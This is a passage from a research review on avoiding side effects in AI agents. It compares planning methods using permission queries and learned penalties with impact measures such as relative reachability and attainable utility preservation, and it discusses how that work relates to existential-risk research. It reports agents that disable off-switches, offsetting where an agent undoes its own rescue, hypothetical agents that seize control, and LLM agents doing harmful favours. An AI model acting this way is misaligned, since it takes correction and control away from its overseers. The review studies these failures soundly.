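| Penalty | 70.5 | 24.1 | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5 | 25.5 | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0 | 20.7 | 36 | 138 |

They conclude that the penalty makes cooperation safer partly by reducing it. But the penalty halved the number of harmful favours while the number of safe ones rose, which supports a more favourable reading. It also led to slightly fewer harmful favours than causal feedback did, although causal feedback produced the most safe ones. The fall in the favour rate from 77.5 to 70.5 percent could be chance, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors even if the 200 tasks were independent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of losing points, because agents with the penalty received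 a record of earlier failures too.

Rules about who may do what had larger effects. In a separate test with both traps and harmless tasks, telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced the favour rate from 86 to 61 percent. The harm rate hardly changed, because owners saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered. Favours stopped when agents were told to make only the changes their own tasks needed, but the requester then could not do its task while the reviewer was away. When the reviewer was always available, there were no favours and the requester passed 93 percent of its tests.

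*The Helpful Agent Problem* cites only two side-effects works, although two of its authors worked on one of them, the 2024 coordination method. It takes the idea of an explicit penalty from that method, and the other work is the 2020 paper that ranked the task above side effects. Most of its theory comes from research on social laws, which are rules that stop agents from interfering with each other. It doesn't cite the work on blame assignment, and its penalty takes the same number of points from both agents. Nobody has therefore shown, in this setting, whether dividing the blame would work better than penalizing all agents equally.

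### Other studies of language-model agents

Other recent studies suggest that the amount of cooperation depends heavily on the model and the setting. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could leave information for each other in a shared store. When a listing showed an agent another agent's entry, it went on to read such an entry in 493 of 501 cases, but whether agents wrote anything depended on the model and, for one model, on a routine workflow instruction. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes models that withheld help even when they lost nothing by helping. The favour rates in *The Helpful Agent Problem* may therefore be a poor guide to other workplaces.

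*HARP* (2026) studies a related problem, measuring how a local harm grows as it spreads through a group of language-model agents. It treats this as a security failure, whereas the agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem* face no attacker and do harm by being helpful.

Several studies also examine which agents are responsible. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) calculates responsibility scores and applies local penalties to limit harm in networks of agents. Triantafyllou et al. (2025), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide the effect of an action among the agents that passed it on. Their tests include a gridworld with agents assisted by language models. Computing the exact Shapley value requires considering every subset of agents, which would be about 34 million for the 25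 robots in the blame-assignment tests.

Assigning responsibility is harder when the agents produce text. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a medical question on which none of three agents clearly opposed an unproven treatment, so an answer drawing on any of them deserved a penalty. The attribution method assigned the penalty to only one. When agents make purchases, the causes of a side effect may not all be agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a harmful order caused by a vendor's web page, the search that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the permission to buy and a review process that let the order repeat. A formula that divides blame only among agents would leave out most of these causes.

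## How do these methods differ from impact measures, and does the difference matter?

An impact measure is a general penalty on how much an agent changes the world, or what can be achieved in it, without a list of specific harms. Researchers in reinforcement learning developed several such measures during the same years as the planning work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give their usual form as

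R(s) = R_task(s) − λ × d(s, b)

Here b is the baseline, the state of affairs against which the measure compares the agent's effects. The deviation d measures how far the current state s is from b, and the weight λ sets how much that deviation counts relative to the task.

### Three ways to measure impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder it has become for the agent to reach other states:

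d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum is over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In the simplest version, this is the agent's highest possible probability of ever reaching x from s. A discounted version is also lower when x takes longer to reach. An older kind of penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

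Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things the agent might be asked to do. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect if it took action a and then pursued only that reward. The bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. The reason is shutdown. An agent that stops its designers from switching it off becomes better able to collect almost any reward, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

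Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the agent a bonus for what it could still do after its current task:

β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × V_i

Each future task i is to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability of that task, and β is a weight. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If no event is random, V_i is γ^max(n, n′), where n is the number of steps to the goal of task i from the agent's state and n′ is the number from the baseline state. Suppose a future task is to put flowers in a vase. If the agent breaks the vase, n is infinite and the agent loses that part of the bonus. If the vase would have broken anyway, n′ is infinite and the agent gets nothing for this task whatever it does, so it has no reason to interfere. Without random events, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

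### A vase on the shortest path

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 8 steps by knocking over a vase or in 10 steps by going around it. Its state records its position and whether the vase is intact.

Under relative reachability, breaking the vase produces a deviation of about 0.5, because about half of all states have an intact vase and the robot can no longer reach any of them. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and the deviation has a weight of 10, breaking the vase adds a penalty of 5 and saves 2 steps, so the robot goes around. At a weight of 3, the added penalty is only 1.5, so the robot breaks the vase. To avoid breaking the vase without being told anything about vases, the robot needs a state that records breakage, a prediction that its route causes it, and a suitable weight.

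The Michigan group's robot treats the vase as locked and already has a safe 10-step route. It may ask for permission to save two steps, and it takes the 10-step route if the user refuses. The robot needs the same state and the same prediction, plus a user who understands the question. If the vase stood in the only doorway and the user refused, the robot would give up its task.

The Massachusetts group's robot must first learn a penalty from people. It has no reason to spare the vase until somebody has objected to this action or a similar one. After that, it goes around the vase if it has at least two steps of slack, but with one step it breaks the vase, however large the penalty. The robot only needs to recognise the situation in which people object, and doesn't have to predict that the vase will break.

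Krakovna and colleagues tested this case in a gridworld in 2020. An agent without the future-task bonus broke the vase in every episode, while one with an exactly calculated bonus never did. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the agent averaged 0.12 side effects per episode. On a harder puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. The agent using the network's estimate caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without the bonus.

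### Four points of difference

| | Impact measure | Feature query | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge about harm | Changes in what the agent can reach or achieve | The user's permissions | People's reactions, or a penalty signal in a simulator |
| Harmless changes | Penalised | Avoided until the user permits them | Free, once feedback has covered them |
| Task against harm | A weight | A strict ban on unpermitted changes | Task first, with slack |
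| State omits the harm | No penalty | No question | One average penalty for harmful and harmless actions |

The first two differences are closely connected, because a measure built without information about harm doesn't distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't. Suppose there is also a discarded paper cup on the floor, which the robot can crush but not repair. Crushing it also removes half of the reachable states, so the penalty is the same as for breaking the vase, and the robot would take a two-step detour to avoid it.

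Counting states has another odd result. If the robot breaks the vase and then crushes the cup, the first loss is a half and the second only a quarter, because half of the states were already unreachable. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first adds a penalty of 0.5, and breaking the other ninety-nine adds slightly less than 0.5 in total. Relative reachability does penalize breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, as its designers intended, but only about twice as much if every state has equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. That would help, but it would also require human input, which the equal-weight version does not need.

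Impact measures can also miss temporary harm. If a car splashes a pedestrian who later dries off, every state is still reachable, so simple relative reachability gives no penalty. A person giving feedback can object to the splash immediately. This difference matters because many of the planning researchers' own examples, such as splashes and bumpy rides, leave the agent's options unchanged.

All three approaches fail when the state records neither the harm nor the circumstances that lead to it. An impact measure needs the state to record the effect, such as a dirty rug, while a learned penalty needs only the circumstances, such as pushing a box across a rug. In the Massachusetts group's box-pushing problem, the state records the type of surface but not whether it is dirty. Relative reachability would not penalize crossing the rug there, but feedback could still teach the robot to avoid it.

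### The choice of baseline

An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline, the obvious choice, may interfere with changes that would happen without it. In one of the 2018 tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares reachability with the starting state takes it off the belt to keep the diner from eating it. The Michigan method has a related weakness because it also compares features with their starting values.

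A second option is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to take the sushi but can cause another problem, called offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

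At each step, Turner and colleagues compare acting with doing nothing from the agent's current state. The agent then has no reason to undo the rescue, but it may also have no reason to undo anything else. In an example from the 2020 paper, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot incurs the penalty when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the robot did nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door.

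Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline allows useful offsetting while preventing harmful offsetting. They consider a 2020 proposal to reward every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent would lose reward by undoing its work. They object that such states can contain side effects of their own, that many tasks have no single point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They propose instead to work out which later events the goal causes, and to prevent the agent from reversing those events while leaving it free to reverse others. This requires a causal model of the environment, and they leave the problem unsolved for tasks without a clear goal state.

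Doing nothing may also be dangerous, since a car on a motorway crashes if its controls go idle. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if inaction is the baseline, a car on a winding road would incur no penalty for spilling coffee inside, because doing nothing would have crashed the car and spilled the coffee too.

A learned penalty needs no baseline, because the person giving feedback judges the action directly. That avoids these problems but makes the penalty depend on the person's judgement.

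### The choice of weight

The weight has to be large enough to prevent harm and small enough to let the agent work. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a cautious agent and lower the weight until it does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

A variation on the vase example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot earns 13 for a delivery but has to tear a paper seal that nobody can repair to make it. Tearing the seal removes half of the reachable states, and breaking the vase as well removes another quarter. With weight λ, the robot's choices are worth the following.

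| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 |
| Deliver, going around the vase | 13 − 10 − 0.5λ |
| Deliver, breaking the vase | 13 − 8 − 0.75λ |

The detour is better than staying put only if λ is below 6, and better than breaking the vase only if λ is above 8, so no weight produces the detour. As the designer lowers λ, the robot stays put until λ reaches about 6.7 and then breaks the vase. Under the 2020 paper's rule, the designer would use the largest weight with which the agent still completes its task, which is just below 6.7. Under the Massachusetts method, the robot would take the detour if it were given two steps of slack.

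Slack doesn't limit the harm, though. With a weighted penalty, severe harm can outweigh any particular delay, provided the harm scores as a large change on the impact measure.

It may not. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI system runs a chemical plant with an impact penalty based on the mass of waste. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more, but harmless, waste. If the penalty's weight is raised far enough, the system shuts down the plant, and if it is lowered, the system can produce more toxic waste. The same penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

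They also describe a problem in environments where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. If walking across a room changes the weather a month later, every action causes a large deviation from the baseline. A large weight on the impact penalty then stops the agent from acting, while a small weight may fail to separate real harm from ordinary disturbance. Better predictions make this worse because a more capable agent foresees more of these deviations.

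*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to attainable utility preservation and adjusts λ while the agent operates. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, and replaces the Q-values with more general scoring functions. The guarantee applies to the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Somebody or something presumably has to identify those outcomes, so the approach gives up some of the independence from human judgement that made the original measure attractive.

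### Do impact measures assume prior knowledge of the harm?

Saisubramanian and colleagues write in their 2022 paper that earlier approaches, including all three measures above, address avoidable side effects and assume "some prior knowledge about the cause and occurrence" of them. Their own methods are for agents without such knowledge.

Attainable utility preservation is a good test of this claim. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, each auxiliary reward assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, so it contained no information about crates, people or vases. Five of these rewards were enough to prevent the side effect in a test where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner. The vase example suggests why so few can work. If future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, breaking the vase reduces how well the agent can do on any auxiliary reward whose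 best state has an intact vase. About half of all random rewards fit that description, so the chance that none of the five would be affected is about 1 in 32.

The agent needs to know what its actions do. It learned this by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000, so it could have pushed crates into corners many times while learning. A real robot would need a simulator or an accurate model. That simulator would only have to show that vases break, whereas the exploring agent in the 2022 paper needs one that also includes the penalty for breaking them.

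The claim is therefore right if "prior knowledge" means being able to represent and predict the effects, but wrong if it means knowing which effects are bad. Saisubramanian and colleagues say more accurately in the survey that these approaches assume an adequate state representation.

Human knowledge can still enter through the penalty's weight. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight that scored best on a hidden performance function representing what the designer wanted. The agent never saw this function, but the researchers needed it to tune the penalty, so they had to know the harm in their test environments even though the formula didn't include it.

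The part of the claim about avoidability doesn't hold for relative reachability, which was designed to reduce harm when some change is unavoidable. In the 2018 box test, every route to the goal moves a box irreversibly, but the agent pushes it to the side, where it can still be moved, instead of into a corner.

### The comparison tables

The survey and the 2022 paper each compare methods in a table. The survey's table compares them on the properties in its taxonomy of side effects, with a dash where a method works for any value of a property. Relative reachability has a dash for five of the seven properties. For the other two, it requires that the agent can observe the side effect and that the effect doesn't stop the task. The Massachusetts group's learned penalty has restrictions on five properties. The survey also gives relative reachability and the future-task bonus a dash for avoidability,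 which contradicts the later statement that they address only avoidable side effects.

The table in the 2022 paper asks four questions about each method.

| Criterion | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | Learned penalty with slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats task and side effects as separate objectives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guarantees a limit on the loss in the task | No | No | Yes |
| Generalises what it has learned about side effects to new states | No | No | Yes |
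| Distinguishes magnitudes of side effect | Yes | No | Yes |

The Massachusetts method is the only one of the eight entries with four ticks. Slack gives a real advantage on the second criterion. The third criterion favours methods that learn about harm from examples, because an impact measure calculates its penalty for a new state directly and has no learned knowledge of harm to generalise.

Two of the other entries are hard to justify. Attainable utility and relative reachability should have the same answer to the first question, because both subtract a weighted penalty from a task reward. On the fourth question, Krakovna and colleagues describe attainable utility as "magnitude-sensitive", and in their 2018 test the agent pushed the box aside under both measures. If the fourth question is instead about how much people mind the harm, neither measure qualifies.

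The choice of criteria matters more than these details. Designers of impact measures might compare methods by whether they work without supervision, whether they cover harms nobody has seen, and whether the agent still accepts being switched off. Attainable utility would do well on all three. Turner and colleagues compared it with relative reachability on five small tests, and it had the best outcome in every one. Relative reachability failed two, because the agent disabled its off-switch in one and put a rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would have passed both tests if it had used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses.

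### An experiment with an adapted measure

The 2022 paper also compares its approach experimentally with relative reachability. Saisubramanian and colleagues say they could not use the measure directly because its assumptions didn't hold in their setting, so they adapted it. They kept the weighted sum but calculated the deviation using a model of the harm, which the agent had learned by asking for the exact penalties of random actions. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and report results for 0.8, which gave the best balance in training.

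The adapted version did poorly no matter how many answers the agent received. With a perfect model of the harm, it did much better, sometimes about as well as the "oracle", an agent that knows every penalty and avoids as much harm as possible.

This experiment provides little evidence about relative reachability because it replaces the original deviation, which measures lost options and needs no information about which effects are harmful, with one that measures harm as people have described it. It compares two ways of using a learned penalty, a weighted sum and a ranking with slack. The ranking did better in these tests, which is useful evidence for slack, though only for weights below 1. The paper doesn't give the units of the deviation, which are needed to interpret the weights, so it is unclear whether 0.9 was a sensible upper limit.

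The gap between the learned and perfect models is also puzzling. The box-pushing problem has so few combinations of features that thousands of exact answers should have produced an almost perfect model, and the same kind of answers worked well with slack. Part of the explanation may be that a weighted sum is more sensitive to errors. An agent that ranks its objectives avoids any positive penalty if its slack allows, whereas an agent that uses a weighted sum takes a detour only if the predicted penalty outweighs it. But that doesn't explain why thousands of additional answers made no difference, and the paper offers no explanation.

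The good result with a perfect model shows that a weighted sum can work when the penalty is accurate. It doesn't show that relative reachability would have worked, because the robot's state had no record of dirt for that measure to use. A fairer test would add that record, give the original relative reachability measure to one agent and human feedback to another, and measure the harm, the delay and the number of questions asked.

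### What feedback can't cover

Learning from people works only if they notice the harm and judge it correctly. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn to avoid side effects in general this way. They expect the result to depend on how varied the supervised situations are and how well the agent generalises from them, both of which are hard to measure. They also think that methods that rely on a list of features, such as the Michigan group's, depend too much on the designer to be general.

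Suppose an agent that frees disk space deletes the only copy of an old archive. Nobody may notice for a year, or connect the loss with the agent by then. An approval request beforehand would help only if the user recognised the file's name. An impact measure could penalise the deletion immediately, because the agent can't restore the archive. Turner and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that gets feedback after each mistake still has to work out which of its actions was to blame.

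In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues also argued that a list of forbidden effects is usually incomplete, and that more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps. This concern is reasonable, but their tests don't settle it because they used simple agents in small gridworlds. The planning methods have mostly been tested on small grids too. Lindner and colleagues do note that later work extended attainable utility preservation to more complex environments.

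Several of these researchers suggest combining the approaches. An impact measure could serve as the agent's starting assumption, which feedback then corrects, so people would have to answer fewer questions. Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent ask for feedback when an action has a high penalty, instead of avoiding the action. In the room with the vase and the paper cup, the robot would ask about both, learn that the cup is rubbish, and stop going around it. It still wouldn't ask about splashing a pedestrian, because the splash would produce no penalty.

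## How separate was this research from work motivated by existential risk, and why?

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and some researchers believe that advanced AI poses one. Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability and future tasks papers, works on side effects partly for this reason. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce existential risks from technology. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she described an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which turns the earth into paperclips as a side effect. Human values are hard to specify, but she hoped that a general rule to have a low impact would be easier. An agent with such a rule might not do exactly what people want, but it could at least avoid catastrophes.

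The planning researchers were mostly concerned with side effects such as dirty rugs and splashed pedestrians, but they knew the impact-measure papers, and the two lines of research had several connections between 2017 and 2022.

### Who cited whom

The table gives a rough measure of the separation by counting how many works with Krakovna, Turner or Lindner as first author each of four papers cites. The four are the Michigan group's 2018 paper, the Massachusetts group's survey and 2022 paper, and the Toronto group's position paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*.

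| Paper | Impact-measure works it cites | Funders it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018 | None | US Air Force Office of Scientific Research; Open Philanthropy Project, through the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Massachusetts survey | Krakovna 2, Turner 2 | Semiconductor Research Corporation |
| Massachusetts, 2022 | Krakovna 2, Turner 2, Lindner 1 | Semiconductor Research Corporation |
| Toronto, 2022 | Krakovna 2, Turner 1 | Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council; Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program; Microsoft Research |

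Zhang and colleagues at Michigan had little to cite, because their paper was in circulation by May 2018 and relative reachability appeared only that year. They did cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the idea of penalising all side effects, and contrasted that approach with their own agent, which can talk to the user. They also cited *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of test environments that Krakovna helped to write.

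The Massachusetts group examined the impact measures in its own work. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues compares ten methods, four of them from papers by Krakovna or Turner, and the 2022 paper includes an experiment with an adapted version of relative reachability. The survey also cites a paper on unintended AI behaviour from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and Stuart Russell's book on the problem of controlling AI.

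The main impact-measure papers appeared between 2018 and 2020. Most of them could have cited only the Michigan work, because the Massachusetts group published its feedback method in 2020 and the Toronto group began publishing on side effects in 2021. Krakovna and colleagues did discuss the Michigan work, but objected that it depends too much on the designer's list of features.

A better test of mutual interest is whether impact-measure researchers used the planning methods once these existed. They don't seem to have run an experiment comparable to the Massachusetts one, such as giving an agent slack or letting it ask about features. In this small sample, planning researchers knew about impact measures and tried to build on or improve them, while impact-measure researchers knew at least the earliest planning work but found little use for it.

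### Workshops, seminars and a comment thread

The Michigan research reached alignment researchers from the beginning. Singh presented it at a 2017 NeurIPS workshop on aligned AI, before the paper came out. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much of the research on risks from advanced AI, partly funded the work through its support for Russell's centre at Berkeley.

In at least one seminar, the two kinds of work were treated as alternative answers to the same question. Garriga Alonso (2018) discussed the Michigan paper together with a 2017 paper on low-impact AI by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein in *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, a seminar at Cambridge University on 30 May 2018. Krakovna credits Armstrong and Levinstein with the idea of comparing an agent's effects with what would happen if it did nothing. In the seminar abstract, Garriga Alonso describes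 the Michigan method as reasonably efficient to compute, but doubts that the human feedback it needs would scale well, and describes the low-impact methods as harder to compute and further from use.

Two weeks later, Turner proposed "whitelisting" in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). A whitelisting agent incurs a penalty for any kind of change that isn't on its list of permitted kinds. A commenter pointed out that Singh's group had just published a closely related paper and asked what advantages Turner's approach had. Turner replied that it was "pretty cool" that another group had a similar idea, which suggests that he hadn't known about their work. He listed several advantages, including that his agent didn't need a complete list of possible side effects and could accept an unknown effect in return for a large reward. He also thought his method could handle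 chance events and that it wasn't clear how the group's method could. He seems to have misread the paper, because its linear program already includes transition probabilities, although its example has none.

The exchange is evidence of both contact and separation. Turner and the Michigan group had started from the same problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and arrived at similar ideas within months of each other, apparently independently. The connection between them depended on one comment from someone who happened to know both pieces of work.

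The survey reached the same readers through the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research relevant to AI alignment. Rohin Shah summarised it there without adding an opinion, but this is weak evidence of indifference because other papers in the issue also received no opinion. Shah had also contributed to the research himself. The survey reviews a method he and others published in 2019, in which a robot infers what people want from how they have already arranged a room.

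The Toronto group tried most deliberately to belong to both fields. Klassen and colleagues presented their work on false beliefs at a machine learning safety workshop at NeurIPS in 2022, and the abstract opens by placing side effects within AI safety research. Their position paper cites work from both fields together and recommends safety tests modeled on *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

Both lines of research also had a link to Oregon State University. Turner did his doctoral research there, and Saisubramanian listed an Oregon State address on the 2022 paper. However, according to the paper's acknowledgments, she did the work as a student in Massachusetts. The shared address therefore can't explain why the paper cites Turner, and it doesn't show that she and Turner later worked together.

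### A dispute about housecleaning robots

The comments on Turner's post include an unusually direct argument for keeping the fields apart. A critic whom Turner calls Abram wrote that whitelisting might help align housecleaning robots but would probably stop helping at some point before AI became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. He thought it best to discourage others from counting such work as AI alignment literature.

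Abram had two main reasons. One was that a large literature on stopping present-day systems from breaking vases could make people feel safe even though its methods would fail badly in very intelligent systems. The other was that outsiders might not be able to tell this literature from research on existential risk, and funders might give it money meant for that research. He objected to research on short-term or medium-term safety whose methods aren't designed to keep working as systems become more capable, but not to the use of the vase as an illustration.

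Another commenter replied that companies would fund a lot of short-term safety research whatever anyone on the forum thought of it. The commenter added that excluding the people who did it could create two hostile camps and tempt those researchers to exaggerate how well their methods would scale. Turner had a similar worry, that a lack of overlap between the communities would cut short-term researchers off from long-term concerns, and said he had weak personal evidence that this was happening. Abram later apologised, and wrote that antagonising newcomers was a poor way to create a good atmosphere for research.

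This thread is the best direct evidence that some people wanted a separation, but it is only one conversation. Abram was criticising a proposal by someone who shared his concern about existential risk, and not the work of the planning researchers. Not everybody who cared about existential risk thought side effects were worth studying. Another commenter doubted that avoiding them would matter in the long run, because instructions such as "make money" or "win this war" can't be carried out without many side effects. An AI system with such an instruction would need a detailed model of its user's values to tell which side effects were acceptable, and a general penalty on side effects might then add little.

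### Different agents

Abram's criticism assumed a different kind of agent. He wanted a definition of low impact that would still work when a very intelligent system searched for ways around it. For example, an agent with an impact penalty might cure a patient and then kill them to offset the change, or seize control of everything to stop other people from changing the world.

A box-pushing robot on a 15×15 grid has no actions that would let it do either of these things, so the Massachusetts group had no practical reason to study such strategies. Conversely, a proof that the robot will lose no more than its slack is of little use to someone who fears that an agent will exploit a gap in the definition of harm.

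Both lines of research still used the same kinds of test. Krakovna's agents also moved boxes and avoided vases in small gridworlds. She told AXRP that she used these tests to check whether a measure behaved as she intuitively expected, and that some were too simple to capture the problem fully. In her sushi test, for example, the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so a penalty based only on whether it can return is the same for every action and doesn't produce the interference the test was meant to reveal.

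She used the grid to make an abstract idea precise, while the planning groups used it as a simplified version of a product. A reader who looked only at the experiments could easily conclude that the two lines of research had the same purpose, which is close to what Abram feared.

### Everyday harm and catastrophe

The planning researchers themselves distinguish the harms they study from catastrophic ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues write in the survey that discussions of side effects have often highlighted catastrophic events. They call these discussions essential, but add that AI systems in general are "carefully designed and tested for such failures before deployment". They consider significant but non-catastrophic side effects equally important, and say that these occur more often and that people tend to overlook them, especially when the only remedy is to withdraw the product and build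 a new one. They accordingly exclude catastrophic harm from the 2022 paper.

The survey offers no evidence for its statement about testing, which fits poorly with the rest of the text. The introduction says there is no way to guarantee that a system will always do the right thing in the open world. The survey's example of a safety-critical side effect is a self-driving car that misses a construction worker's hand signals. This example belongs to a category that, according to the survey, requires companies to suspend a system already in use. There would be little need for that category if testing before release reliably found such failures.

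The statement is more plausible if it refers only to familiar disasters. Engineers know that a car must not hit people, so they test for collisions, while few would think to test whether it splashes them. But this defence works only if engineers know what a catastrophe would look like and can stage one safely.

Researchers worried about existential risk doubt both conditions. In a note to his 2018 post, Turner argued that if an advanced system ran successfully but behaved differently from what people expected, they would have no chance to catch up on alignment theory. On that view, correcting an agent after its first mistakes would be too late to prevent the most serious ones. This objection applies to the Massachusetts group's learning methods, because the agent starts with no knowledge of side effects and learns about them after deployment, from people's feedback or by exploring.

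This difference may also explain why planning researchers borrowed more from existential risk researchers than the other way around, although that is an inference. A penalty designed to prevent catastrophes might also stop a robot from damaging a rug, so planning researchers had reason to try one. Planning methods are much less useful for preventing an existential catastrophe, because they put the task first, usually rely on people to notice the harm, and exclude catastrophic harm by definition.

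A focus on mild harm doesn't fully explain the separation, because the Michigan method isn't limited to mild harm. It forbids all changes that the user hasn't permitted, even useful ones. Of the planning methods, it is the closest in spirit to an impact measure, and alignment researchers seem to have discussed it most.

### Should an agent need people to identify the harm?

The two lines also began with different views about human feedback. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments for side effects in reinforcement learning, takes the structure of its harm measure from Krakovna and colleagues. The agent should leave certain patterns in these environments alone, but its reward gives it no reason to. According to the paper, explicit penalties would trivially teach the agent to avoid these side effects, but no one can list every possible side effect. A safe agent must therefore learn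 to avoid them without knowing in advance which ones the test will measure.

By this standard, a person who rejected the harmful actions one by one would defeat the purpose of the test. The Massachusetts group regards the same procedure as the solution, because only the user knows how much a clean rug matters. Researchers in one line of work could therefore count an experiment as a success while those in the other objected that the agent had been told which actions were harmful.

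By 2021 this disagreement had become much smaller. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Krakovna to compare a butterfly whose wings change the weather a year later with someone who deliberately sends a hurricane towards a major city. Both change the world greatly, and it is hard to say why only one should count as a side effect without mentioning what people care about. Krakovna replied that it was probably impossible to build a useful impact measure that ignored human values, a point she credited to Shah. She also cited Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, nobody minds, but if it is special, the spill matters. An impact measure can't distinguish these cases without some information about people's preferences.

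She suggested that this information could enter through the features the measure uses or through the weights it gives to different options. She acknowledged the objection that learning these preferences might be no easier than learning human values in general, and said she wasn't certain of the answer. She thought a separate term for low impact might make the resulting reward function easier for people to interpret. The Massachusetts group gives a similar reason for keeping its learned penalty separate from the task reward.

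Lindner and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in the same year, that a satisfactory measure needs some approximation of what people actually want.

The disagreement about feedback therefore helps explain the separation up to about 2020, but not afterwards. Once impact-measure researchers accepted that they needed information about preferences, the planning group's comparison of approvals, corrections and demonstrations was directly relevant to them. They don't seem to have used it, which suggests that something else kept the two lines of research separate.

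### Funding, conferences and forums

The Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, supported the Massachusetts work, but there is no sign that it influenced the choice of harms to study. An industry funder might be expected to prefer reliable products to speculation about superintelligence, which could help explain the separation, but an acknowledgment shows only who paid for the research.

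The other groups also do not fit the pattern. Open Philanthropy and the US Air Force both helped to pay for the Michigan research on carpets and boxes. The Toronto group acknowledges support from Canadian public programmes and Microsoft, and made at least as much effort to reach AI safety researchers. The people in the 2018 thread did worry about funding, but as a future problem. Turner thought that less well-connected funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, might confuse the two kinds of research, but he would have been surprised if the Future of Life Institute had done so.

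Publication venues don't separate the lines of research well either. The Michigan paper appeared at IJCAI, a general AI conference, in 2018. Krakovna and colleagues presented relative reachability at a safety workshop at the same conference in 2019, and the Massachusetts group published at IJCAI in 2020. The Michigan and Toronto groups both published at AAAI, another general conference. Its organizer also co-sponsored the ethics conference where Turner's first paper on attainable utility appeared.

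The two groups differed more in how they discussed their work. Turner posted his whitelisting idea on 16 June 2018, readers identified its main weakness, and a post about overcoming that weakness followed on 30 June. The Massachusetts group submitted its long paper to a journal in December 2021, and it was published in May 2022. A planning researcher who read only journals and conference papers would have missed most of the argument about whitelisting, and a forum reader would have learned about planning research mainly when somebody posted a link. This probably made the separation worse, though that is an inference from how each group published, and the planning researchers still cited the main papers.

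Another possible cause is the choice of technique. The newsletter issue that covered the survey also summarised a study by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, which sorted AI research into 14 kinds of technique, including planning and scheduling. They found that safety research tends to neglect techniques that aren't dominant, and that it takes about five years to follow a new one. Shah suggested that this may be sensible, because most of the systems people use will probably rely on the dominant technique.

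This explanation fits the Toronto group best. In its position paper, the group observed that nearly all work on side effects used MDPs or similar models, often with reinforcement learning, and that researchers in symbolic planning had hardly considered the problem. The explanation fits the Michigan and Massachusetts groups less well, because their agents use the same mathematical model as the impact measures.

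### Have the two lines converged?

By 2025 and 2026, the planning researchers were working mainly on making their methods more practical. Rustagi and colleagues let an agent's priorities depend on where it is, and Anand and Saisubramanian tested their method of choosing questions with thirty people and a real robot arm. These papers continue the programme the survey described, in which people help a deployed system correct harms that are serious but not catastrophic.

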